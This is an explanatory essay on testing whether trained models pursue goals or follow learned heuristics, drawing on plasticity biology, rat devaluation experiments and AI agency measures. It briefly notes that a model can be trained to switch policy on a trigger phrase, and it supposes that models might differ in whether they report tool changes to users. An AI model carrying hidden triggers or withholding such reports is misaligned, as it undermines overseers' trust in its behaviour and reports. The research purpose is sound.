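When both action and outcome vary, the system may be acting at random, pursuing a goal incompetently (like the steering device), or holding some other outcome steady. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that they follow light intensity, but evolution probably favoured this behaviour for a benefit that usually comes with it, such as avoiding predators. Under a misleading lamp, the plankton could keep their light level constant while their exposure to predators varied. An experimenter who recorded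 only that exposure would miss the stable outcome. An experimenter would make the same mistake with the maze agent that goes to red objects by recording only how often it reached a door.

### Persistence and plasticity as signs of a goal

Philosophers and psychologists have long treated a stable outcome reached by varying actions as a sign of purpose. In 1890 the American psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and never go round it. Their path is fixed, and they reach the magnet only by accident. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way, so his end stays fixed while his path can change indefinitely.

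James also described how a headless frog uses its right foot to wipe acid off its right knee. If that foot is then amputated, the frog often uses the left one, but sometimes it only moves the stump. Some physiologists took the switch to the left foot as evidence of purpose, since a simple trigger would only have moved the stump.

In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers tried to turn this idea into a definition that did not mention minds. Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must modify its behaviour in relation to its target. Ernest Nagel later combined two properties, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines as follows:

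- A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, and so stays on course for that outcome.
- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.

On this account, a disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. Rewording a café's booking messages would not count as one, because the right order stays the same.

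Nagel's sense of "plasticity" is narrower than the biologists', because it requires the variation to lead to the outcome. "Goal plasticity" is a clearer name for the philosophers' property.

The biologist Daniel McShea proposed an explanation of how systems come to have both properties. In his view, a goal-directed entity moves within a larger "field" that directs it back after a deviation, as a chemical gradient directs a bacterium towards food. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) states that, on this theory, goal-directedness does not require intentions.

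Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, also found a way to measure the two properties. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the proportion that would go towards the goal by chance. An entity that moves at random scores 0 on average, and one that always approaches the goal scores 1. For goal plasticity they use Q = 1/S, where S is the extra length of path for each extra unit of starting distance. An entity that goes straight to the goal scores 1, and one that travels two extra metres for each extra metre of distance scores 0.5.

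Lee and McShea tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant. Over most of the channel, persistence was about 0.04, meaning about 52% of moves went the right way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Goal plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the finishing line was. They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. The person's persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at most distances and was higher where the warmth could be felt, but goal plasticity was only 0.18. Lee and McShea stress that the tasks were too different to compare the person and the bacteria fairly. They conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components.

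To use these measures, the experimenter must know where the goal is. Lee and McShea do not set a minimum score for calling a system goal-directed, but they do suggest comparing successive generations of AI-guided robots. Although they do not propose it, one could also calculate a model's persistence separately for each goal it might have. In the maze example, a high score for red objects and a low one for doors would suggest that the agent was pursuing red objects.

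### Does a thermostat have a goal?

Critics say persistence and goal plasticity are too easy to satisfy. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push and reaches it from any point on the side, but hardly anyone would say the marble has a goal. Nagel replied that a goal-directed system has several internal parts that respond to changes in one another. When a target ship moves, a homing torpedo's sensors detect a change in the sound, and other parts turn the rudder. The marble has no such parts. Nagel also added a requirement meant to exclude simple effects of physical law, though Okasha finds it "somewhat obscure".

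Nagel's reply excludes the marble but still counts the thermostat as goal-directed. Defenders of the account generally accept this, since they wanted a theory that covered machines as well as organisms. The conclusion is less strange on Lee and McShea's view that goal-directedness comes in degrees, because a thermostat can then be goal-directed to a much smaller degree than a falcon.

A more serious difficulty is that behaviour may not reveal which goal a system has. Tugby takes up an old example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but this is not enough to make catching a mouse its goal, because it would also go to a bowl of cream, and cream was not why it crouched there. It might even abandon a mouse if its owner offered salmon. Tugby argues that philosophers who define goals by what a system would do have struggled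 to exclude such cases without making the definition circular or trivial, and explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a real property that cannot be reduced to facts about what a system would do.

Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes form a genuine category only if they share an internal mechanism. If they don't, people may simply be projecting purposes onto them. He suggests that the best candidate for this mechanism is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. Tugby doubts that simple systems literally contain such representations. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) object to building any explanation into the definition of goal-directed behaviour, arguing that researchers should first describe the behaviour and then investigate its causes.

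Knowing which changes a trained model can handle helps more in predicting its behaviour than settling the dispute over the word "goal". A thermostat copes with open windows and cold nights by following one rule: turn on when the room is too cold. If someone connected its "on" signal to an air conditioner, it would keep cooling a cold room. It handles changes in the state of the room but not a change in contingency (here, what its signal does), so it does not behave as an adaptive optimiser would.

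Animals can also make detours by following simple rules. *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, seem to study the terrain before they set off, and will take a roundabout path even if they lose sight of their prey on the way. Okasha cites experiments showing that the spider doesn't plan its route but chooses its direction at each moment by a rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. The rule works because those lines usually lead towards the prey in the spider's surroundings. A model that makes successful detours in a simulated city might likewise be following a local cue, and tests in which that cue always leads the right way could not distinguish this from planning.

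### Switch-like norms

Some reaction norms are flat almost everywhere but have one abrupt jump. In the simplest case the trait z depends on a threshold θ:

z = z₁ if C < θ, and z = z₂ if C ≥ θ

The organism takes one fixed form below the threshold and another above it. Schlichting and Smith give several examples. The worm *C. elegans* develops into a special larva, the dauer, when food is short. The butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has a wet-season form and a dry-season form. In social insects, cues early in development determine an individual's caste. Once a cue has triggered a cascade of gene activity, development follows only one of the possible pathways.

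Such a system can be extremely sensitive to its cue. Some seeds lie buried for years, then start to germinate after as little as a millisecond of light, which normally means something has disturbed the soil. As with the *Daphnia* helmet, nothing checks whether the response will help. Developers can give a language model a similar structure by training it to follow one policy when a certain phrase appears in the prompt and another when it doesn't.

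Blood clotting also depends on a trigger of this kind. Hill and colleagues explain that platelets, the cell fragments that help form clots, have no receptors for injury itself. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, which they reliably meet when a blood vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call such a signal a marker, and argue that biological mistakes and mimicry are possible because different things can share a marker. For example, a clot can form when it should not and block an artery.

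Relying on cues does not by itself make a system a heuristic, because every organism and model must learn about the world through some signal. Hill and colleagues also describe markers that end an action, such as stopping an animal from eating, and markers that animals acquire through learning. An adaptive optimiser also needs information about the results of its actions. A seed that has started to germinate cannot use such information to try again.

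Standard statistics can make a switch look like a gradual response. Suppose a model orders 10 sandwiches at cue levels 0, 1 and 2, and 30 at levels 3 and 4. A straight line fitted to these points has a slope of 6 and captures 75% of the variance, which suggests that orders rise steadily with the cue, when they actually jump between levels 2 and 3. Averages can mislead too. Near the threshold, a model might order 10 on half its runs and 30 on the other half, giving an average of 20, which it never orders. Experimenters who suspect a switch should therefore add cue levels around the jump and look at individual runs as well as averages.

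### Hidden reaction norms

Canalisation can also hide differences between individuals. *Phenotypic plasticity* (Nicoglou, 2014) describes experiments by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky on fruit flies with a mutation that deforms the abdomen. For generations the flies looked normal as long as they ate dry food, so nobody could have picked out the mutants by examining them. When their offspring ate moist food, the deformity appeared immediately.

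Schlichting and Smith call these unexpressed responses hidden reaction norms. When selection favours one form in the usual environment, different genotypes may converge on it. Their remaining differences do not affect fitness there, so selection does not remove them. New conditions can exceed the limits of canalisation and expose these differences.

A single genotype can also have responses that nobody has yet seen. Waddington exposed fly eggs to ether, and some developed into adults with the body plan of a known mutant, bithorax. When other researchers restricted gas exchange in the plant *Arabidopsis*, its leaf pores formed unusual clusters like those of known mutants. Waddington thought selection could eventually make such a response appear without the unusual conditions, a process he called genetic assimilation.

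The same reasoning applies to two trained models that behave identically in testing, although Schlichting and Smith discuss only organisms. Training rewards behaviour in the training conditions, so it does not favour either of two sets of weights that behave the same there, however differently they would behave elsewhere. This was roughly true of the bracket networks and the BERT copies. If Li and colleagues are right that some networks suppressed an early rule only on familiar strings, that rule closely resembles the flies' hidden deformity.

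The usual statistical estimates do not detect hidden differences. A random-slope model fitted to the orders of café models A and C within their training range would estimate no variance between them in intercept or slope, and would predict that they agree at every other cue value. Their test scores would not help a developer choose the café model that orders better on a day with three coaches.

If two models agree in one new condition, that is evidence only about the behaviour and condition tested. Schlichting and Smith report a study that exposed more than 100 natural strains of *Arabidopsis* to light like that reflected from neighbouring plants. Some strains responded strongly by growing taller and others by flowering earlier, and the strength of one response did not predict the strength of the other. Similarly, two models might make the same plans after their tools change but differ in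 whether they report the change to the user.

Systems with identical test results may have no hidden differences. The one-layer bracket networks all failed to learn the nesting rule, so they did not vary on that point. Hidden responses are also not always harmful. Schlichting and Smith regard them as raw material for evolution, because a newly exposed form sometimes suits the new conditions better than the old one did.

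## Changing what an action achieves and watching whether behaviour follows

To find out why café model A orders the right number of sandwiches, an experimenter has to change the link between bookings and sales. Psychologists have run similar experiments on rats for more than forty years. They keep the cues the same, change what an action leads to or what its result is worth, and check whether the animal still performs the action.

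A rat may press a lever because pressing brings food and it wants the food, which psychologists call goal-directed behaviour. Or, after many rewarded presses, the sight of the lever may trigger pressing regardless of what pressing now brings, which they call a habit. A habit is very close to a learned heuristic, and goal-directed behaviour is very close to adaptive optimisation, although the psychologists who drew the distinction were studying animals.

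A small calculation shows what the experimenter can change. Suppose pressing costs the rat some effort, c, and a food pellet is worth v to it. The contingency, ΔP, is the probability of a pellet after a press minus the probability of one without a press. Pressing is then better than not pressing by

ΔP × v − c

Outcome devaluation lowers v, the value of the outcome, and contingency degradation lowers ΔP, the amount by which pressing the lever raises the probability of that outcome. A goal-directed rat should stop pressing once either change makes the net value of pressing negative. If the pressing is a habit, it does not depend on v or ΔP, so it continues.

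### Outcome devaluation

The standard design comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food. They also received a second food that came whether or not they pressed.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the other food.
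3. The rats returned to the lever, but pressing no longer produced any food. Psychologists call this an extinction test.
4. The rats could then earn food again, which let the experimenters check that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The experimenters created the aversion by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (recounted in Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). In the extinction test, rats that disliked the food they had earned pressed less than the control rats. The control rats had also acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference.

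The test has to take place without food. If each press delivered an unpleasant pellet, even a rat acting from habit would soon learn to press less. Without pellets, the rat must combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a gentler version. Rats that had learned one action for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets ate one of the foods freely for an hour. They could then perform either action for ten minutes, but neither was rewarded. Afterwards the experimenters offered both foods and measured how much of each the rats ate, to verify that the free meal had lowered the value of the food they had eaten freely.

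A researcher could apply the design to a trained model, though this is an inference from the animal work. They would train the model to obtain some outcome, give it separate evidence that the outcome is no longer worth having, and then test it without feedback.

A rat may also have to taste a food again to learn that it has become unpleasant. Balleine and Dickinson had found earlier that, after a single pairing of sucrose with illness, only rats that tasted the sucrose again pressed the lever less in the extinction test. In the 2005 experiments, Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, a lever press and a chain pull, to get sucrose. Rats made ill straight after training performed the second action less in the next day's test, but they performed the first action less only if they had tasted the sucrose again.

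One of a rat's actions can therefore look goal-directed while another looks habitual. The same could be true of a software agent that takes several steps to reach a result, so a researcher should test early and late steps separately.

### The effect of long training

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, credit Adams with discovering that rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but after extensive training go on pressing as if the food were still good. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that this effect has been replicated repeatedly in animals and humans, and that researchers treat it as a key check on computer models of habit.

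Other results are less consistent. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) reports the opposite result. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less, as a group, when they had drunk alcohol beforehand. With further training, some rats became less sensitive and others more sensitive. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports no effect of repetition in people and notes that the effect does not always replicate in animals.

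Even when pressing persists, long training may not have made it a habit. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and later tested them when they were less hungry. Moderately trained rats pressed less if they had previously tasted the pellets while less hungry. The same tasting had no effect after extended training, but the experimenters traced this to the rats having eaten more pellets while hungry. When given more chances to taste the pellets while less hungry, even heavily trained rats pressed less. They had apparently been acting on an outdated estimate of the pellets' value.

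Long training can therefore make rats' responding habitual, but an experimenter cannot assume that it has.

### Contingency degradation

Contingency degradation removes the link between an action and food without changing how attractive the food is. If a rat receives a pellet with probability 0.8 after pressing a lever and never receives one otherwise, the contingency is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. When the experimenter starts delivering pellets with probability 0.8 whether or not the rat presses, the contingency falls to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

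Suppose a pellet has a value of 10 and each press carries a penalty of 1. Pressing is then worth 7 more than not pressing before the change, and 1 less after it. An agent that tracks consequences should stop pressing and collect the free pellets, while a habitual agent keeps pressing as before.

Two details of the design affect how to interpret the result. Unless pressing takes effort or carries a penalty, an agent that tracks consequences has no reason to stop, because it gets as much food by pressing as by waiting. And because food still follows 80% of presses, an agent can't discover that pressing no longer helps unless it sometimes leaves the lever alone.

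*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first problem by making the contingency negative. Students could press a key when a shape appeared on a screen. During training, pressing earned coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned none. In the test, pressing still earned coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing earned them with probability 0.9, so the contingency fell from 0.6 to −0.3. The instructions had warned students that coins might arrive without a press.

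Over three days, each student had 24 two-minute training blocks with one shape and six with another. Among the 50 students analysed in the first experiment, the average press rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 per second for the heavily trained shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. The extra training made no difference in that experiment or in two further ones.

People may override a habit when they have time to think. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) points to experiments in which the same people responded habitually when forced to answer quickly but were goal-directed when they had longer to prepare. A comparable test for a language model, which the paper does not suggest, would compare the model's behaviour with and without a chance to reason before acting.

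### When the two tests disagree

Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures no longer responded to contingency degradation but still responded to devaluation. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes ways of storing what an agent has learned that could make artificial agents, too, respond to one change but not the other.

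One agent might store a full model of its environment, recording separately where each action leads and what each result is worth. Another might store only one value for each action, such as "pressing is worth 8". The successor representation falls between these two and stores how often the agent can expect to reach each future state. To value an action, the agent multiplies the expected number of visits to each state by that state's current worth, then adds up the results.

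In the lever example, an agent with a successor representation stores 0.8 expected pellets for pressing and none for waiting. If a pellet's worth drops from 10 to −10, the value of pressing changes from 8 to −8 at once, and the agent stops pressing. If pellets start arriving for free, the agent keeps pressing until it learns that waiting now also yields 0.8 expected pellets. The table shows the results for each agent.

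| What the agent stores | Pellets lose their worth | Pellets start arriving for free |
|---|---|---|
| Full model of the environment | Stops once it learns the new worth | Stops once it updates the affected part of the model |
| Successor representation | Stops once it learns the new worth | Continues until it relearns its expectations |
| One value per action | Continues until it relearns the value | Continues until it relearns the value |

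An agent with a successor representation would look like an adaptive optimiser in a devaluation test, but it cannot adapt immediately when its actions start producing different outcomes. Researchers need both a devaluation test and a contingency test to distinguish it from an agent with a full model.

### Why practice could make an agent rigid

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, offer an explanation of why behaviour might become harder to change with practice. They built an agent from two neural networks that receive the same inputs. A control policy, π, chooses the actions. A default policy, π₀, proposes actions of its own, and training pushes it to stay simple. The two train together to maximise

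E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

Here E[R] is the expected reward, λ sets the size of the penalty, and L is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something. L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy, and L(π | π₀) is the information needed to describe how the control policy differs from it. The agent therefore does best by collecting reward while keeping its behaviour easy to describe.

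When Moskovitz and colleagues degraded the contingency early in training, the agent soon stopped performing the action that had earned reward. The longer it had trained, the more slowly it stopped. At first only the control policy favours the rewarded action, and it can change quickly. With continued reward, the default policy gradually comes to favour the action too, because matching the control policy reduces the last term of the formula. Once the default policy strongly favours the action, the same term penalises the control policy for abandoning it.

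Suppose that after the change the control policy should press only 5% of the time. If the default policy presses 50% of the time, the penalty for departing from it is about 0.7 bits per decision. If long training has brought the default to 99%, the penalty is about 6.0 bits. Removing the default policy from the trained agent weakened the effect, which is consistent with this account.

Removing the control policy, by contrast, left a network that ignored the instruction about where to go in a navigation task with two possible goals and went to the goal that had come up more often in training. Agents with the penalty also learned new tasks faster than agents without it, provided the tasks resembled earlier ones. Pressure towards simple behaviour may therefore help an agent learn related tasks but also make its old responses harder to change.

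The explanation depends on a default policy that learns alongside the agent. Many reinforcement-learning systems penalise departures from a reference policy, but a fixed reference cannot acquire a new habit. The penalty also acts only through training, so it explains how readily further training changes behaviour, but not whether a model with frozen weights would respond to a change in what its actions achieve.

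### A causal definition of agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent using the idea behind these tests. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

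Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

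If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the cheese is instead usually on the left (q = 0.1), the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should choose left. It should also choose left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips (p = 0.25). If both change, right is best again.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish between changing a variable and changing its mechanism, the rule that determines it. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square after it has chosen changes only its position on that trial. This can't affect the mouse's choice, so it doesn't show why the mouse chose as it did. Changing the slip probability for every trial changes the mechanism that determines the mouse's position. A mouse that learns from earlier trials can adapt to this, and whether it adapts shows whether its choices depend on where they lead.

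Further interventions can show what the agent wants. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese equally easy to get from every square and then changes the slip probability again. A mouse that wanted only the cheese would have no reason to adjust its choices, because its position no longer affects how easily it can get the cheese. A mouse that valued the right-hand square for its own sake would still adjust.

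The result of this test depends on what the experimenter allows to adapt. The thermostat that kept cooling a cold room did not adapt, but Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because its weights no longer change.

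This distinction matches the one between the training-recipe and fixed-weights mappings. If a developer retrains a model in a changed environment and it then behaves differently, the training process has responded to the change, but this doesn't show how the old weights would have behaved. To find that out, the developer must keep the weights fixed and let the model receive information about the change as it runs.

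A fixed language model may still adjust its actions through in-context learning after it reads about a change or receives feedback on its attempts. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to describe a change to humans in words, and the same is true of language models. Their general conclusion about frozen policies therefore doesn't settle whether a particular language model is an agent.

A fixed model might also pass by using responses stored during training. If training included both normal and reversed controls, with a warning light for the reversed ones, the model could have learned one response for each state of the light. It would then change its behaviour correctly without working out what its actions now do. An experimenter can guard against this by making a change that did not occur in training, but it is hard to be sure that a change is new to a model trained on much of the internet.

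### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The causal definition gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

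The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and n_D is the number of options. The candidate policies π′ represent agents that pursue U with different degrees of skill. For each achievable level of utility, the candidate is the most random policy that achieves it. The score therefore measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues U than by guessing at random.

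Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting candidate also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark cases like this last one, but they use the version without the sign.

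The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a small grid world, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when the goal was at its largest. Many policies reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a system was optimising for it.

A system that scores high in one environment may still be a lookup table, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the system's actions in the situations it meets. A table with two entries, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right", produces the same actions as a mouse that works out how to reach the cheese, so both score 0.69.

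The two behave differently if someone reverses the controls, so that choosing left moves the mouse right. A mouse that understands the change reverses its choices and still gets the cheese. The table sends the mouse the wrong way every time, yet it still scores 0.69 by the simpler formula and scores −0.69 only when the sign is added. A researcher using MEG to detect heuristics would therefore need to recalculate it after an intervention and keep the sign.

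MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes behaviour only under the conditions measured. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from goals that merely fit the behaviour seen under the original conditions, but leave this to future work. For example, while every door is red, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" would predict the movements of the maze agent from the first section equally well.

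The choice of variables matters too. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any system that always responds the same way gets the highest possible score for "wanting" to produce its own actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the causal definition because it requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms, and whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on those labels.

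### Checking that the change was detectable

A subject that has not formed a habit can still fail any of these tests if it does not detect the change, so every test needs a control for this. Adams and Dickinson checked the strength of the aversions, and Molinero and colleagues asked their students after each block how far their presses had produced or prevented coins. On average the students noticed that the contingency had become negative, but individuals differed widely. Kenton and colleagues include the same condition in their definition by requiring that the mouse be aware of the new odds.

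The dispute over human habits shows what can go wrong without a good control. In 2009 a brain-imaging study led by Elizabeth Tricomi reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for food they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of training pressed less. Three later studies did not reproduce the difference. Two of them concluded that the task creates habits within a day, because many participants kept pressing after either amount of training.

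Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these participants still wanted the food, since nobody had to eat it during the test and some people may have been saving it for later. They therefore replaced food with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participants money. Among 107 participants, the amount of training again had no effect, but far fewer people seemed habitual. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the devaluation instructions. In a reanalysis of data from two of the earlier studies, people also looked more habitual where the devaluation had worked less well.

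The earlier studies had checked that the food became less appealing, but only on average. The average can fall because a few participants like the food much less, even if others like it as much as before. Similarly, a researcher who compares several trained models should check that each one has detected the change.

For a trained model, the following checks are inferences from the animal and human work:

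- Ask the model, in a separate run, what its action will now lead to. If it cannot answer in words, test whether it can predict the result in some other way.
- Instruct it directly to perform the new best action, to confirm that it can.
- Repeat the test with an explicit notice of the change.

The second check is necessary because a model may detect a change but lack the skill to respond to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. If a model correctly predicts the new result and can perform the alternative action but still repeats the old one, that is good evidence of a learned heuristic.

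A rat that presses at every opportunity never discovers that the pellets are now free, and this failure to find out can be seen as part of its rigidity. A deployed model may likewise receive plenty of evidence that its tools have changed and never use it. If the aim is to predict performance, such failures should count against the model, because it performs badly whether or not it knows about the change. To identify the cause, researchers need to run the test both with and without an explicit notice of the change. If the notice restores good behaviour, the model was failing because it hadn't found out about the change.

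### Devaluation-style tests on language models

Researchers began to try parts of these designs on language models in 2026. The closest to outcome devaluation seems to be *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each model received pairs of prompts asking for the same piece of work, such as an essay, a grant proposal or a translation from Chinese. The prompts in a pair differed only in what success would achieve, such as saving lives in different countries or bringing about different policies. Judges who could not see the promised consequences then compared the two pieces of work.

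If the models had been working for the outcomes, they should have done better work for those they preferred. The paper instead reports that the models' behaviour did not match their preferences. The test resembles devaluation because the task stays the same while the value of its result changes. Unlike the rats, the models had no training period in which their work earned the outcome, and they only read about the consequences. A model may have treated the stakes as fictional, or done its best whatever was at stake. The result is evidence that stated consequences do not reliably motivate these models, but it doesn't establish that they were following habits.

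*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a design closer to the animal experiments, but does not run it. A language model would move through a maze in which some moves lead to tiles called Gold and others to tiles called Mold. After each move, the experimenter would steer the model, which means altering its internal activity, in a positive direction for Gold and a negative one for Mold. The model would receive no feedback in words.

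The experimenter would then stop the steering and observe whether the model still sought Gold. This stage corresponds to the extinction test. Next, the experimenter could reverse the steering, train the model again and repeat the test without steering. If the model treats the steering as reward, it should now seek Mold. The reversal would show whether the model can relearn from changed rewards within a conversation, but not whether it could infer the right action from separate facts, as the rats did, because it would experience the new result of each move directly.

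Language models may also have the relevant information and not act on it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) studied language-model agents in a grid and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers could tell from the models' internal activity which available actions would lead to better results later, but the agents did not reliably choose those actions. Changing the activity associated with this information improved the agents' behaviour. Such an agent could pass a test of whether it had detected a change and still behave as before.

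## Which training conditions produce flexible or fixed responses

Changing what an action achieves can show whether a trained model's responses are fixed, but not why they became fixed. For organisms, biologists have a general rule that selection favours plasticity when the environment varies and reliable cues indicate what it currently requires. Selection favours fixed traits when conditions are stable, when cues are poor, or when the drawbacks of plasticity outweigh its benefits.

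A small calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose a *Daphnia* has a fitness of 10 with the right form for its pond and 6 with the wrong one, and predators are present in half of all years. An animal with a fixed form averages 8. A plastic animal that loses 1 to maintain the ability to respond, and whose cue is right 90% of the time, averages 8.6. If the cue is right 70% of the time, the average falls to 7.8, below that of the fixed form. If predators are present in 95% of years, an animal that always grows a helmet averages 9.8, while a plastic animal with a perfect cue averages 9.

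Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, tested part of this rule on living organisms. They grew 32 lines of a salt-tolerant alga for 500 generations in randomly changing salinity, and the lines evolved less plasticity in their form where salinity was less predictable. However, *Experimental evolution of environmental tolerance, acclimation, and physiological plasticity*, which followed 25 populations of the same species for over 200 generations, found only weak evidence that predictability affected how they evolved.

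In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained artificial agents that could learn during their lifetimes. Depending on the training conditions, the agents either gathered information and adapted or relied on hardcoded behaviour. Hardcoding was best for features of the environment that never changed, and also where adapting would have been very useful but would have taken too much of the agent's remaining life.

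Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) found a similar limit in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*. Their simulated agents had to learn which ingredients made food valuable, and the values sometimes switched. The agents evolved to learn more slowly when feedback was noisy, and in some conditions they hardly learned at all. They learned fastest when the values switched at an intermediate rate. When the values switched too quickly to follow, the agents did better by staying near the average of the two environments.

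### How a sloping reaction norm evolves

Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated the evolution of a straight-line reaction norm, P = a + bC, where P is the trait and C is the cue. Each organism inherited its intercept (a) and slope (b) from one parent, with small random changes. The population cycled through ten environments, each with its own cue value and best trait value. The best value was always 6 − 2C, so a line with an intercept of 6 and a slope of −2 would suit all ten.

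Fitness fell as the trait moved away from its best value. It also fell with the steepness of the slope, whether or not the organism ever needed to respond. In any single environment, a flat line at the right height therefore beat a sloping line that produced the same trait. Rago and colleagues varied how often the environment changed:

| Environment changes | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Ten times per lifetime | The best slope, in under 3,000 generations |
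| Every generation | The best slope |
| Every 4,000 generations | An average slope of zero, with fresh adaptation after each change |

Plasticity is easy to explain when each organism experiences ten environments, because a flexible organism does better within its own lifetime. The result is more surprising when the environment changes only between generations. Each organism then experienced a single environment, where its slope only lowered its fitness, yet the population still evolved the slope that worked best across all ten.

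This happens because of how a population adapts just after a change. Suppose a population has a flat line at 4, the best value when C is 1. C then rises to 3, where the best value is 0. A lower intercept would bring the trait closer to 0, but so would a negative slope, and at C = 3 each unit of slope moves the trait three times as far as a unit of intercept. The population therefore adapts partly by becoming plastic.

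Once the trait reaches 0, the population can improve further only by removing the penalty for having a slope. Over thousands of generations, the slope shrinks back to zero while the intercept falls to compensate, so when C returns to 1, the population is as badly prepared as before.

If the environment changes sooner, some of the slope survives and the next round of adaptation builds on it. In a simplified calculation that ignores the cost, the population always makes the smallest combined change in intercept and slope that reaches the new best value. As C alternates between 3 and 1, the slope goes to −1.2, −0.4, −1.36, −0.72, −1.49, −0.98 and so on, approaching −2 over time. Half of these steps move away from −2, but they are smaller than the steps towards it.

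Rago and colleagues tested the usual explanation, that plastic and non-plastic lineages coexist long enough to compete across several environments. They simulated a population with a single genotype, which kept a mutation only if it raised fitness immediately. The results were the same, even though this population could not contain competing lineages.

Their explanation relies on a "learning rate", the amount of genetic change a population accumulates in each environment. This rate rises with larger mutations, larger populations, stronger selection and more time between changes. To check that the effect was not specific to the time between changes, they kept the environment changing every 4,000 generations but cut the typical mutation to a hundredth of its former size. The population now evolved the best slope, although it took much longer.

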